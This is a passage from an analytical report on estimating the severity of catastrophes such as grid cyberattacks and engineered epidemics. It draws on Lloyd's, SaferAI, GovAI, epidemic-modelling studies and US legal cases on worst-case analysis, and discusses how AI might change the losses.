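Lloyd's and the Cambridge researchers used both a value for lost electricity and a model of the national economy. They calculated direct losses sector by sector, then fed the disruption into a commercial economic model to estimate the loss of gross domestic product (GDP) over five years. They did this for three versions of the attack:

| Generators damaged | Weeks until 90% have power | Equivalent days of total blackout | Direct loss | Five-year GDP loss |
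|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 3.78 | $61 billion | $243 billion |
| 50 | 3 | 8.08 | $130 billion | $544 billion |
| 100 | 4 | 13.83 | $223 billion | $1,024 billion |

Direct losses come to $16.1 billion per day of total blackout in all three versions. The blackout region normally produces roughly $16 billion a day, since it accounts for 32% of the US economy, which was worth about $18 trillion in 2015. The estimate therefore allows for little production on backup power and little recovery of lost output afterwards.

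The five-year loss is four times the direct loss in the mildest version and 4.6 times in the worst. The researchers calculated it by assuming that consumption and labour productivity in the blackout region would halve, that the region's exports would stop, and that market confidence would fall by 5%, 10% or 20%, depending on the version. The region held 29.5% of the population, so halving its consumption for 3.78 of the 91 days in a quarter lowers national consumption by 0.61%. The assumed fall in confidence has no direct link to the amount of undelivered power, and it doubles between the second and third versions while the length of the blackout rises by 71%. Some of the extra loss in the worst version therefore comes from a judgement about how investors and consumers would react.

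In the scenario, heat kills nursing-home residents and a chemical leak into the water supply makes 10,000 people ill, harms that lost GDP does not measure. Lloyd's estimated that insurers would pay $21.4 billion in the mildest version, about 9% of the economic loss, and $71.1 billion in the worst. Lloyd's did not use the attack's probability to calculate the losses, but did consider it when choosing the scenario. It judged the attack improbable, but still within the one-in-200-year standard that insurers must be able to withstand.

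In a 2023 scenario, Lloyd's estimated that an attack on a major payments system would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. A payments failure can stop trade in places that still have power, so the loss depends less on geography than it does in a blackout.

### Attacks prescribed for insurers

The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, through which the government shares insurers' losses from terrorist attacks, asks insurers to estimate the severity of an attack that officials have specified. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes the programme's 2024 request, which describes a bomb that spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta. The request specifies the time, the place, the wind and the area of contamination. Insurers then estimate what they would pay for property damage, interrupted business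 and injured workers.

An insurer can estimate its losses from a hypothetical attack by finding which of its policies cover addresses in the contaminated area and applying each policy's terms. It doesn't need to know how likely the attack is. Because every insurer works from the same event, officials can add up the estimates and see whether losses are concentrated in a few firms. The total covers only insured losses, and a different wind direction would affect different policyholders.

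Carpenter and colleagues want to extend the practice to AI. They propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance underwriters independently estimate the losses and probabilities.

### SaferAI's cyber risk models

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, treats severity as one factor in yearly risk. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. In their ransomware example, 10 groups each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million, so the total is about $102 million a year.

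Only the $0.8 million is a severity estimate. It combines $650,000 for recovery with an average ransom of $165,000, which allows for victims who refuse to pay. The figures are unstable even for a crime this common. In the industry survey behind the estimate, average recovery costs across companies of all sizes fell by almost half between 2024 and 2025.

In two of the nine models, a leading state hacking organisation sabotages a US electricity distributor. In the smaller case, the distributor serves about 500,000 customers, and tens of thousands of them lose power for several hours to several days. In the larger case, the distributor serves 7 to 9 million customers, and the attack cuts off about 1 million of them and 3 to 5 gigawatts of demand.

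The worked example uses an outage of 4 gigawatts, the midpoint of the larger case. Over three days, it would cost about $2.9 billion at $10,000 per megawatt-hour. That fits the scenario, in which the attackers aim to cause billions of dollars in direct losses without provoking unequivocal retaliation. In the smaller case, if 50,000 customers who use an average of 1.3 kilowatts each lose power for two days, they go without about 3,100 megawatt-hours, worth $31 million at the same value per megawatt-hour.

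The attackers' restraint limits the severity in both cases. An attacker who did not fear retaliation might keep the power off for longer or strike several utilities, and engineering data alone are not enough to decide which kind of attacker to assume. Murray and colleagues also warn that damage per attack probably has a heavy tail, so rare, very large events account for much of the average. They do not recommend using their exact numbers for decisions. A companion paper on the method, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), does not claim that it suits diffuse harms that cascade over time, such as disruption of the labour market.

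### Comparison with real losses

NotPetya is usually considered the most expensive cyberattack on record. In June 2017, this malicious software spread from Ukraine to companies around the world and made their computers unusable. The damage is usually estimated at $10 billion. Among the victims, the shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and the drugmaker Merck lost $870 million according to press accounts or $1.4 billion according to its insurance claim. Since estimates of one company's loss can differ that much even after the event, the worldwide total is only a rough guide.

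NotPetya's $10 billion in losses is about a twenty-fourth of the loss in the mildest Lloyd's scenario. *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, examines whether an attack on the grid could do $100 billion of damage and argues that it would have to disrupt infrastructure far more than NotPetya did. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that $100 billion of damage would take a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off about 225,000 customers and, by published accounts, left about 73 megawatt-hours undelivered, worth $0.7 million at $10,000 per megawatt-hour.

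Dividing each loss by the number of people affected and the days they spent without power makes the estimates comparable. GovAI's figures work out to about $140 per person per day. The direct losses in the mildest Lloyd's scenario come to about $170, and the five-year loss to about $690. The largest blackout in US history, which was accidental, left about 50 million people without power in August 2003 and cost the country an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion. If the average outage lasted a day, that was $80 to $200 per person per day at 2003 prices.

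The direct estimates are therefore fairly consistent, and the main disagreement is over how much lasting economic damage to add. A week-long blackout would have to affect 100 million people to cause $100 billion in losses at $140 per person per day, but only about 21 million at $690. A rule that applies to attacks causing $100 billion of damage would cover very different events depending on whether the total included lasting damage.

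Studies that count only a utility's own costs produce much smaller numbers. Krohl, Basnet and Zografopoulos (2026), in *Economic Impact Assessment of Denial-of-Service and Time-Delay Attacks on Advanced Metering Infrastructure*, simulated attacks on the communications of smart meters, which send customers' electricity use to the utility. In one simulation with eight meters, the system failed to collect 5.31% of readings. The researchers assumed that a utility with missing readings would underestimate demand and have to buy the same share of its electricity at short notice. They calculated the daily cost as:

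meters × daily use per meter × share of readings lost × price of electricity

For 10,000 meters using 0.032 megawatt-hours a day each, the cost is $1,009 at a price of $59.38 per megawatt-hour and $5,097 at $300, a price seen in a severe cold spell. For 1.5 million meters, the cost is $151,300 to $764,600 a day. Even these figures may be too high, since a utility can estimate missing data from past use and would have paid for most of that electricity anyway.

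No customers lose power in the simulated attack. If the same 1.5 million customers did, they would go without 48,000 megawatt-hours a day, worth $480 million at $10,000 per megawatt-hour. That is more than 600 times the highest estimate in the smart-meter study, so a small loss from one attack on the grid is a poor guide to the loss from another.

### Which parts AI could change

AI could let attackers hit more targets at once. GovAI concludes that no single technical skill prevents a $100 billion attack on the grid. The main obstacle is coordinating different kinds of work against dozens to hundreds of targets, and AI systems working in parallel could do some of this coordination. Losses would rise unevenly with the number of targets, because disabling a few more plants might change nothing while the grid had spare capacity, and then one more could start a blackout across several states.

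The design of the grid also affects how many targets an attacker has to disrupt. Solar panels, batteries and other small power sources are spreading across the United States, and Johns Hopkins APL's *Surfing the Wave* (2025) argues that they can make the grid more resilient by giving an adversary more targets to disrupt. AI could weaken that protection by making each extra target easier to attack. Companies are also using AI to control many small sources together, so an attacker who gained access to one company's systems might not need to attack each source separately.

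An AI system's speed affects the severity of an attack only after the attack begins. Shortening months of preparation makes an attack more likely but does not make the resulting blackout larger. During the attack, more customers lose power if the system acts faster than operators can isolate the affected equipment.

AI could lengthen or shorten the time it takes to restore power. In the 4-gigawatt example, each extra day without power adds 96,000 megawatt-hours of lost electricity, or nearly $1 billion at $10,000 per megawatt-hour. Attackers who used AI to find equipment that is slow to replace could add many days. But CSIS's *AI for the Grid* notes that AI tools can also help operators restore service quickly after an outage. In the Lloyd's scenario, parts of New York City stay dark for up to two weeks because utilities do not know why their generators failed. AI that found the cause sooner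 would shorten the blackout, even if it did not speed up repairs.

AI has much less effect on what an outage of a given size and length costs. It doesn't change how much electricity a region needs, and it has little effect on how much food spoils or which suppliers a factory depends on. SaferAI's ransomware model shows a similar pattern. Murray and colleagues had AI models act as experts and estimate how AI would change each factor. The most likely recovery cost per attack rose from $650,000 without AI to about $700,000 with the models of late 2025, and to about $760,000 with a model that could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks. The most likely number of criminal groups rose more steeply, from 10 to 12 and then to about 18. These estimates may be too low, because the simulated experts tended to predict smaller increases than human experts did.

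## How uncertain are the severity estimates themselves?

Severity estimates can be imprecise even though analysts have more evidence about severity than about likelihood. In one of the most detailed public models of AI-enabled bioterrorism, the death toll of an attack is as uncertain as how often people would attempt one.

### A model that includes both halves

Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, estimated the yearly deaths from epidemics started deliberately by lone attackers or groups of up to five people. The model multiplies six factors. The first three give the number of people capable of an attack: how many have the education and money, what share of them could make a known virus in a laboratory, and what share could also get past practical obstacles such as the police. The fourth is the share of capable people who try in a given year. The fifth is the chance that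 a release grows into an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people, and the sixth is the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti estimated these factors separately for about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science or engineering, and 200 million others. For the biologists, the estimates and their 90% ranges are:

| Factor | Central estimate | 90% range | Top of range ÷ bottom |
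|---|---|---|---|
| People with the training and money | 150,000 | 40,000 to 400,000 | 10 |
| Share who could make a virus | 20% | 5% to 50% | 10 |
| Share who would get past practical obstacles | 65% | 40% to 100% | 2.5 |
| Attempts a year per million capable people | 0.3 | 0.03 to 3 | 100 |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 10% to 40% | 4 |
| Deaths in the epidemic | 2.5 million | 0.1 to 10 million | 100 |

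The first three central estimates give 19,500 capable biologists. At 0.3 attempts per million, the chance that one of them tries is about 0.6% a year. The chance of an epidemic is a fifth of that, or 0.12%. The other two groups add a little, and the total in Righetti's simulations is 0.15% a year.

The second calculation assumes that AI models have crossed two capability thresholds that would call for safeguards: in a controlled trial, they raise the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus from 1% to 11%, and they help novices write an attack plan that expert judges rate as satisfactory. Righetti also assumed that AI would double the biologists' success rate in the laboratory and the rate of attempts in the other two groups. The number of capable people then rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises less, from 0.15% to about 1.0%, because most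 of the newly capable people belong to groups that are less inclined to attack. Deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, before any safeguards.

These figures, which Righetti calls expected deaths, are the medians of 100,000 simulations, and the averages are higher. The 90% range for the first figure runs from 146 to 35,000. If the simulated totals are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the average is about four times the median, or about 8,000 deaths a year without AI and more than 50,000 with it.

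Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians for the AI scenario were a 0.6% chance of an epidemic and 8,000 deaths a year, somewhat lower than Righetti's figures, which they had seen first. Their typical range spanned a factor of 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and 1,000 for yearly deaths. Including severity therefore made the range about ten times wider than for likelihood alone.

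Righetti nonetheless rates the available evidence as high for severity and low for intent, and both ratings are reasonable. The range for intent is wide because almost nobody has attempted such an attack, police forces may keep failed plots secret, and forecasters' guesses span several orders of magnitude. The historical record on deaths is fairly good, but that range is also wide because epidemics differ enormously. An analyst can narrow it by specifying the virus, as in the final-size calculations, but the result then applies only to that virus.

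### Inputs and model structure

Early in an outbreak, several sets of values for a virus's properties can fit the same data. *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous* (Koenen, Balvert and colleagues, 2021) varied four uncertain inputs in a simulation of Covid-19. Several combinations produced realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care patients, but very different numbers of infected and immune people. That affects the estimate of deaths still to come. If 1,000 people have died, a fatality ratio of 1% implies 100,000 infections so far, and 0.2% implies 500,000. In the second case, each future infection is a fifth as deadly and more people are already immune.

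Errors in the inputs also compound while an epidemic is growing. If the weekly growth factor is 10% higher than a modeller assumed, there will be 2.6 times as many cases as estimated after ten weeks.

CovidSim, the Imperial College London simulation that helped persuade the British government to suppress Covid-19 in March 2020, has 940 inputs. Researchers in Amsterdam, London and Poznań later picked the 19 that seemed to matter most, gave each a plausible range, and ran the simulation 3,000 times for each of two sets of policies. The standard deviation was about 20% of the average for the inputs, but for predicted deaths it was 61% under the stricter policies and 39% under the looser ones. The simulation therefore roughly tripled the relative uncertainty in the first case and doubled it in the second.

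Under the stricter policies, Imperial had originally projected 8,700 British deaths over 800 days. The average of the 3,000 runs was roughly twice that, and the upper tail reached five or six times the original projection. Three inputs accounted for half to two-thirds of the variation. One was the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. The other two described the response to the virus, namely the effect of distancing on contacts and the delay before patients isolated.

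The choice of equations adds further error. *John Cross, epidemic theory, and mathematically modeling the Norwich smallpox epidemic* (Olson and Reluga, 2024) fits several models to an outbreak that killed 530 people in Norwich, England, in 1819. John Cross, a local surgeon, recorded the deaths month by month. His notes imply that about one patient in six died and that at most 13,333 of the city's 40,000 inhabitants were susceptible. A model with random mixing could reproduce the deaths only with parameter values that conflict with modern knowledge of smallpox, but a network model, in which each person has a limited set of contacts, reproduced them with values close to modern ones.

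An analyst who used modern values and assumed random mixing would have predicted nearly three times the actual number of deaths. With an R0 of 5 and a third of the city susceptible, the final-size equation gives about 9,000 cases and 1,500 deaths. The vaccinations that doctors gave during the epidemic may explain part of the gap.

Adding detail to a model does not always improve its estimates. In *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest*, a simple model and a more complex one produced similar outbreaks, and reasonable changes to the complex model's additional settings affected the results more than switching models did. Modellers must choose a value for each mechanism they add, often without data.

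### Human response

People change their behaviour when they see others dying, and governments intervene. The Imperial group estimated in March 2020 that about 510,000 people in Britain would die if nobody did anything. The country locked down a week later, so the actual death toll doesn't test that estimate. Its estimate of 8,700 deaths assumed that the government would impose and lift restrictions whenever intensive-care admissions crossed set levels, which the government did not do. By March 2022, more than 160,000 people in the UK had died within 28 days of a positive test.

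The epidemic had also started earlier than the simulation assumed, and more contagious variants appeared later. Even the 3,000 runs with varied inputs did not match recorded deaths under either set of policies, because they all shared assumptions about when the outbreak started and the rules for intervening. The group had offered its runs to compare policies, not to forecast. Its main conclusions, that Britain would need several measures at once and that doing nothing would be disastrous, did not depend on the exact death tolls.

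Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, cite modelling in which uncontrolled spread would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries as Covid-19 did. Park, Kim and Lee (2021), in *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics*, added a weak feedback to an epidemic model, so that people became more careful as the disease spread. This delayed the peak by up to 50%. A later peak leaves more time for a vaccine to arrive, so a wrong assumption about behaviour also makes the estimated death toll wrong.

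Even after a catastrophe, nobody knows the exact death toll. The usual figure of 7 million Covid-19 deaths includes only those in official records. Estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without the pandemic, range from 15 to 20 million. Any test of a model against Covid-19 is therefore subject to the same two- to threefold uncertainty.

### Chance in the first infections

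Most people with Covid-19 infected nobody, while a few infected dozens, a pattern that epidemiologists call superspreading. Whether a new outbreak grows or dies out therefore depends heavily on chance. If each case infected two others on average and everybody were equally infectious, an outbreak that began with one person would die out about 20% of the time. With the same average and a degree of superspreading that epidemiologists have often estimated for Covid-19, 74% of cases would infect nobody, and the outbreak would die out 89% of the time. An outbreak that began with ten people would still die out 31% of the time.

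These figures use the standard description of superspreading, the negative binomial distribution, which probably understates the largest events. According to *Evidence that coronavirus superspreading is fat-tailed*, the number of people each case infects has a heavier tail than that distribution allows. The variance measured in a small sample can then be misleading, because one very large cluster would change it.

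Chance matters much less once thousands of people are ill, because lucky and unlucky cases average out, though it still affects the timing. *Simulation of the COVID-19 epidemic on the social network of Slovenia* separates uncertainty about the effect of government measures from uncertainty that would remain if those effects were known, such as who catches the virus first and whom they happen to meet. The second kind is small for an established pandemic. An analysis that assumes the epidemic has taken hold mostly counts this randomness as part of likelihood rather than severity, as Righetti does with the fifth factor. When authorities contain an outbreak, however, chance still affects the death toll.

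### Cascades and failure to recover

Harm in one system can increase the harm in another. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's fictional pandemic, most deaths came from a shortage of ventilators. If the pandemic had also kept power-plant workers at home, blackouts would have stopped some of the ventilators hospitals had. Severity models rarely include such links, partly because specialists in epidemics and specialists in power grids use separate models.

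Links of this kind also widen the range, because bad outcomes tend to occur together. Suppose a toll is the product of three factors, and each could be three times higher or lower than its best estimate. If the factors are independent, their errors partly cancel, and the toll could be about 6.7 times higher or lower. If all three are three times higher at once, the toll will be 27 times higher. Overwhelmed hospitals, a late vaccine and a frightened public are not independent, so an estimate that treats them as independent will have too narrow a range.

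Most economic estimates also assume a return to normal. Righetti assumes that a pandemic reduces output for two years, and the Lloyd's estimates for a blackout cover only five. A 1% loss of world output is about $1.2 trillion a year, or $6 trillion over five years. If the loss were permanent, its present value would be about $40 trillion at a discount rate of 3% a year. Economies have usually recovered from disasters, but economists have no example of an industrial country losing most of its electricity for months, so they have no data on how long recovery would take or whether it would be complete.

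### Heavy tails

Some quantities cluster around their average. Others have a heavy tail, as the damage from cyberattacks probably does. In an example Righetti gave the reviewers, half of epidemics kill 10,000 people, 40% kill 100,000, and 10% kill 10 million. The average is about 1 million deaths, but 90% of epidemics kill 100,000 people or fewer, and the deadliest 10% account for 96% of the average. An analyst who had seen only five such epidemics would probably not have seen one that killed 10 million.

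Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. In their data, the Black Death accounts for 39% of all deaths and the four largest epidemics together account for 82%. Without the Black Death, the average falls to 3 million.

Marani and colleagues found a similar pattern in 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, of which 182 had a known duration and death toll. They measured intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population. At high intensities, the chance that an epidemic exceeds intensity *i* is proportional to *i*<sup>−0.71</sup>, so a tenfold rise in intensity cuts the chance only to about a fifth. By their fitted curve, about one in 14 epidemics that would kill at least 8,000 people a year in today's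 population reaches the recorded intensity of Covid-19, and about one in 110 reaches that of the 1918 influenza, which was 17 times as intense.

Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, explains how ordinary variation in growth can produce such extremes. An outbreak that doubles every week is about 1,000 times larger after ten weeks and a million times larger after twenty. Write the toll as X = L·exp(Y), where L is a minimum size and Y is the total growth. If Y follows an exponential distribution, so that the chance of exceeding *y* is exp(−αy), then:

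P(X > x) = (x/L)^(−α)

The death toll follows a power law, even though the growth has a thin tail. If the power law's tail exponent, α, is 1 or less, its mean is infinite.

An epidemic cannot kill more people than exist, so Cirillo and Taleb fitted the tail with the world's population as an upper limit. Their corrected average is 7 million deaths, compared with 4.9 million in the raw data. The corrected average is higher because it accounts for epidemics larger than any on record, which the shape of the tail suggests are possible. They then repeated the analysis 10,000 times with every death toll randomly altered by up to 20%, and another 10,000 times with up to seven epidemics deleted. The tail remained heavy throughout.

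Researchers dispute how heavy the tail of epidemic deaths is. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted the same data with a log-normal distribution, whose average is always finite, and found that it stayed very close to a power law until beyond the largest epidemics in the data. Corral's log-normal fit implies that about 1.6% of epidemics in this class kill more than 100 million people, while the power law implies about 3.7%. For more than a billion deaths, the figures are about 0.25% and 1.7%, a sevenfold difference that historical data can't resolve.

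Righetti's estimate of deaths has the same problem. It draws mainly on the work of Marani and colleagues, a later adjustment of that work and a survey of forecasters, and most of the resulting estimates of the average lie between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. The Black Death is the only epidemic on Cirillo and Taleb's list with a central estimate above 100 million deaths, so the average depends heavily on how an analyst treats events that have happened about once.

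These records may not apply to an engineered virus. Marani and colleagues left out epidemics that vaccines or treatments had ended, so their curve describes a world without modern medicine. Antibiotics can now cure plague, which caused the Black Death. But an attacker is trying to do harm. Righetti points out that an attacker might choose the virus that is easiest to make instead of the deadliest, but would probably avoid the mildest. Experts in the forecasting survey thought a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100 million people was far less likely than the historical curve implies.

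Cirillo and Taleb conclude that epidemic models "should never be used for precautionary risk management", and that uncertain inputs undermine scenarios as well as single estimates. They want planners to look at extremes, as Dutch engineers do when they base the height of dykes on the highest seas rather than the average. This is a good argument against treating the average run of a model as the expected toll, but a much weaker one against using models to compare responses, since past death tolls don't show how many people an earlier vaccine would save.

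### When the model itself is wrong

A range from a simulation covers only the errors that the modeller thought to vary. The philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the consequence in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about very small probabilities. Let X be an event and A the claim that the analysis is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

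Most risk assessments report only the first term on the right, P(X given A), as if it were the whole answer. The same argument applies to estimates of very high death tolls. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance that a pandemic, once it has begun, kills more than 100 million people. An analyst is 90% sure that the model is sound, and thinks the chance would be 10% if it were not. The overall chance is then (0.9 × 1%) + (0.1 × 10%) = 1.9%. If better data cut the model's figure tenfold, the total would fall only to about 1.1%, because most of it would come from the possibility that the model is flawed.

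A severity estimate can be wrong because of a mistaken assumption. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, released about 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 6, because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would not react. Their arithmetic was correct, and varying the inputs they had considered would not have revealed the error.

Nobody can calculate the 10% in the example, but analysts can allow for it. Righetti asked the reviewers for an overall judgement as well as the six factors, so that they could depart from the model's result if they distrusted its structure. Several did, though on the whole their judgements stayed near the calculated figures.

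### What the estimates can still support

Most of these problems weaken an upper limit on severity more than a lower one. An analyst can set a lower limit by choosing the mildest defensible value for every disputed input. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's scenario, that limit would be the roughly 12 million deaths expected even with enough ventilators. Heavy tails do not undermine a lower limit, because the very large epidemics that analysts argue about can only raise the average. Righetti's lowest estimate is still 400,000 deaths per epidemic after removing every epidemic above 100 million deaths. A lower limit does assume that the outbreak has taken hold and that the response is no better than the one specified.

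Ranges that span a factor of ten are often defensible too. The estimates of average deaths, with and without the largest epidemics, all lie between 0.4 and 4.5 million, an 11-fold range. That is precise enough for a choice that would change only if the average were below 10,000 or above a billion, but not for one that depends on whether the average is above or below 1 million.

Comparisons between options can be more reliable than the figures being compared, because an error that affects both figures equally cancels out. If epidemics killed a fifth as many people as Righetti assumed, yearly deaths would be a fifth as high both with and without AI, and AI would still multiply them by seven. Likewise, doubling the fatality ratio in the South Korean smallpox model would roughly double deaths under both weak and strong distancing, and strong distancing would still prevent about three-quarters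 of them.

An error in a severity estimate does not cancel out if it affects one option more than another. In another of Righetti's scenarios, AI also helps attackers find a virus comparable to the one that caused Covid-19. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but average deaths per epidemic rise from 2.5 million to 10 million, and yearly deaths from 14,000 to 52,000. Almost all of that increase depends on how deadly the new virus would be, and there is no historical record of that. Similarly, errors about when smallpox patients become infectious affected estimates for contact tracing more than those for mass vaccination.

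## Can a worst case be defined without judging how likely it is?

Every severity estimate so far began with a scenario that somebody chose. The Nuclear Threat Initiative chose a virus that leaves 10% of infected people needing a ventilator, and Lloyd's chose an attack that damages 50 generators. Either could have chosen something worse, such as 20% of infected people or 200 generators, and then something worse again, so an analyst who wants the worst case has to stop somewhere. Analysts are usually told to stop at the worst "credible", "plausible" or "reasonable" scenario. But planners call a scenario incredible when they think it too unlikely to prepare for, so an analyst who never mentions probability may still have used it to choose the scenario.

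### Reasoning from what is possible

The sociologist Lee Clarke argues that people should think about disasters in terms of what is possible as well as what is probable. In *Worst Cases*, Clarke (2005) objects to the view that worrying about low-probability events is irrational, and describes a way of thinking that puts consequences ahead of probabilities. In *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, he gives everyday examples. Air passengers know that a crash is extremely unlikely, but they also know what happens when a plane gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet, and Clarke thinks it reasonable to worry about both. People also buy life insurance even though they will probably not die today.

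Both examples involve likelihood. Passengers board the plane because they believe it will almost certainly land, and insurers set their premiums from death rates. Few people would pay as much to insure against a meteorite. In a later paper, *Possibilistic thinking*, Clarke argues that large disasters are too irregular to give a useful probability distribution, and recommends stressing consequences "while not ignoring their likelihood".

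Clarke also accepts that "worst cases can always be worse". In 2005, Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans with water from Lake Pontchartrain. Clarke had expected more damage because the worst-case scenarios had the Mississippi River flooding the city too, even though they were based on only a category 3 hurricane on a scale that goes up to 5.

In *Worst-Case Thinking*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2010) argues that this kind of reasoning leads to bad decisions. People imagine the worst possible outcome and then act "as if it were a certainty", which leaves them with only half of a cost-benefit comparison. This objection applies more to decisions than to estimates, since someone can calculate that a virus would kill 60 million people without acting as though it will. But a government that ranked threats by their worst cases alone would give the most money to the departments that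 imagined the worst scenarios, however unlikely those scenarios were.

### What counts as possible

The philosopher Gregor Betz tries to make the idea of possibility precise enough for analysts to use. In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, Betz (2016) distinguishes real possibility from epistemic possibility. An outcome is really possible if the world could actually bring it about, and epistemically possible if it is consistent with what people know. Analysts can check an outcome only against what they know, so calling it really possible means claiming that it fits current knowledge and that this knowledge includes everything anyone could know about the matter. Calling it really impossible means claiming that it conflicts with current knowledge and that this knowledge is correct.

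Betz calls a possibility verified if somebody has shown that it is consistent with current knowledge, and falsified if somebody has shown that it is not. A pandemic that kills tens of millions of people is verified, because influenza did so in 1918. A pandemic that kills 10 billion is falsified, because there are only 8.2 billion people. A virus that spreads as easily as measles and kills most of the people it infects is neither, as long as nobody has shown whether biology allows the combination.

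These labels contain no probabilities, but they do not settle what the worst case is. Planners who count only verified possibilities will leave out whatever nobody has yet demonstrated, which could include the worst uses of a new technology. If they instead count everything that nobody has falsified, the worst pandemic kills everyone, and the same is probably true of several other threats. Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, treats this as a dilemma and proposes that scientists report finer grades of possibility instead of just calling an outcome possible. Planners would then know more, but they would still have to decide which grade to prepare for.

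Betz cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's point that, under deep uncertainty, the line between possible and impossible matters as much as the decision rule. With maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, moving that line can reverse the decision. Betz (2016), in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, lists errors that come from assigning probabilities without good grounds, such as assuming that four published scenarios are each 25% likely, and errors that come from neglecting relevant possibilities.

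### The reasonable worst case

The British government openly uses likelihood both to choose its worst-case scenarios and to score them. Its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each threat. Officials and experts look for the worst plausible form the threat could take, after discarding highly unlikely variations. They then score the scenario's impact and its likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards, or two years for deliberate attacks. For an attack, they consider the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability.

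In the 2023 register's pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill and up to 840,000 people die, which implies that about 2.5% of the sick die. Officials put its likelihood at between 5% and 25% over five years.

The register also shows how badly the discarding step can go wrong. The 2017 edition had separate entries for pandemic influenza and for other emerging infectious diseases. Its estimate for the second category was that several thousand people would fall ill and up to 100 would die. Covid-19, which belonged to that category, had killed more than 160,000 people in the UK by March 2022. In 2024 the public inquiry into the pandemic recommended that the government assess a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on a single reasonable worst case for each threat.

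### The American worst-case rule

American judges have had to decide whether an agency may refuse to study a harmful event because nobody knows its probability. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them, but does not tell them what to decide. An agency must write a detailed environmental impact statement unless a shorter assessment shows that the effects will not be significant.

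Until 1986, the White House Council on Environmental Quality's regulations under this law required a worst-case analysis from any agency that lacked important information and could not obtain it at a reasonable cost. The council's 1981 guidance gave the example of a power plant whose cooling system might suck in young fish. If nobody knew how many, the agency had to consider the possible loss of the whole fishery. The regulations also required "an indication of the probability or improbability" of the worst case, and the guidance told agencies to describe milder and more probable events too.

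In 1986 the council replaced the rule with one that required agencies to summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the foreseeable effects using generally accepted methods. Agencies still had to consider low-probability catastrophes, as long as credible evidence supported the analysis and it did not rest on "pure conjecture". The new standard was close to Betz's idea of a verified possibility, because it required evidence that the harm could happen, not that it probably would. But agencies had to study only reasonably foreseeable effects, and deciding which effects qualify is partly a judgement of likelihood.

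The Supreme Court considered the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a case about a proposed ski resort in a national forest in Washington state. A lower court had ordered the Forest Service to analyse the worst case for the local mule deer. The Supreme Court reversed that order, holding that the 1986 amendment had ended the worst-case requirement and that the law itself had never contained one.

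### The Diablo Canyon case

In December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks, the utility Pacific Gas and Electric applied to store spent nuclear fuel in steel and concrete casks at its Diablo Canyon power plant in California. A local group called San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, together with the Sierra Club, asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to study what a terrorist attack on the casks would do to the environment. The NRC refused for four reasons, most of which would apply equally well to an AI-enabled attack:

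- An attack was too far removed from the expected consequences of granting a licence.
- Nobody could determine the risk of an attack, so the analysis would probably be meaningless.
- The law did not require a worst-case analysis.
- A public process was the wrong place to discuss sensitive security information.

In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected all four of the NRC's reasons for not studying a terrorist attack on the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The court had earlier ruled that the Air Force could build a military radio network without studying nuclear war, because the connection was "remote and highly speculative". It applied the same test to Diablo Canyon and reached the opposite answer. The NRC was carrying out a "top to bottom" review of security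 against terrorists, and since 1977 it had required plants to defend themselves against a hypothetical attack of specified strength. The judges found it hard to see how the agency could do this and also hold that such attacks were too remote to study.

The judges wrote that "the numeric probability of a specific attack is not required" to work out how attackers might strike, where the plant was vulnerable and how much radioactive material might escape. The NRC had accepted this in 1983, in a proposed policy on severe accidents. For sabotage and other events with little data, it had recommended using scenarios and expert judgement, either numerical or qualitative.

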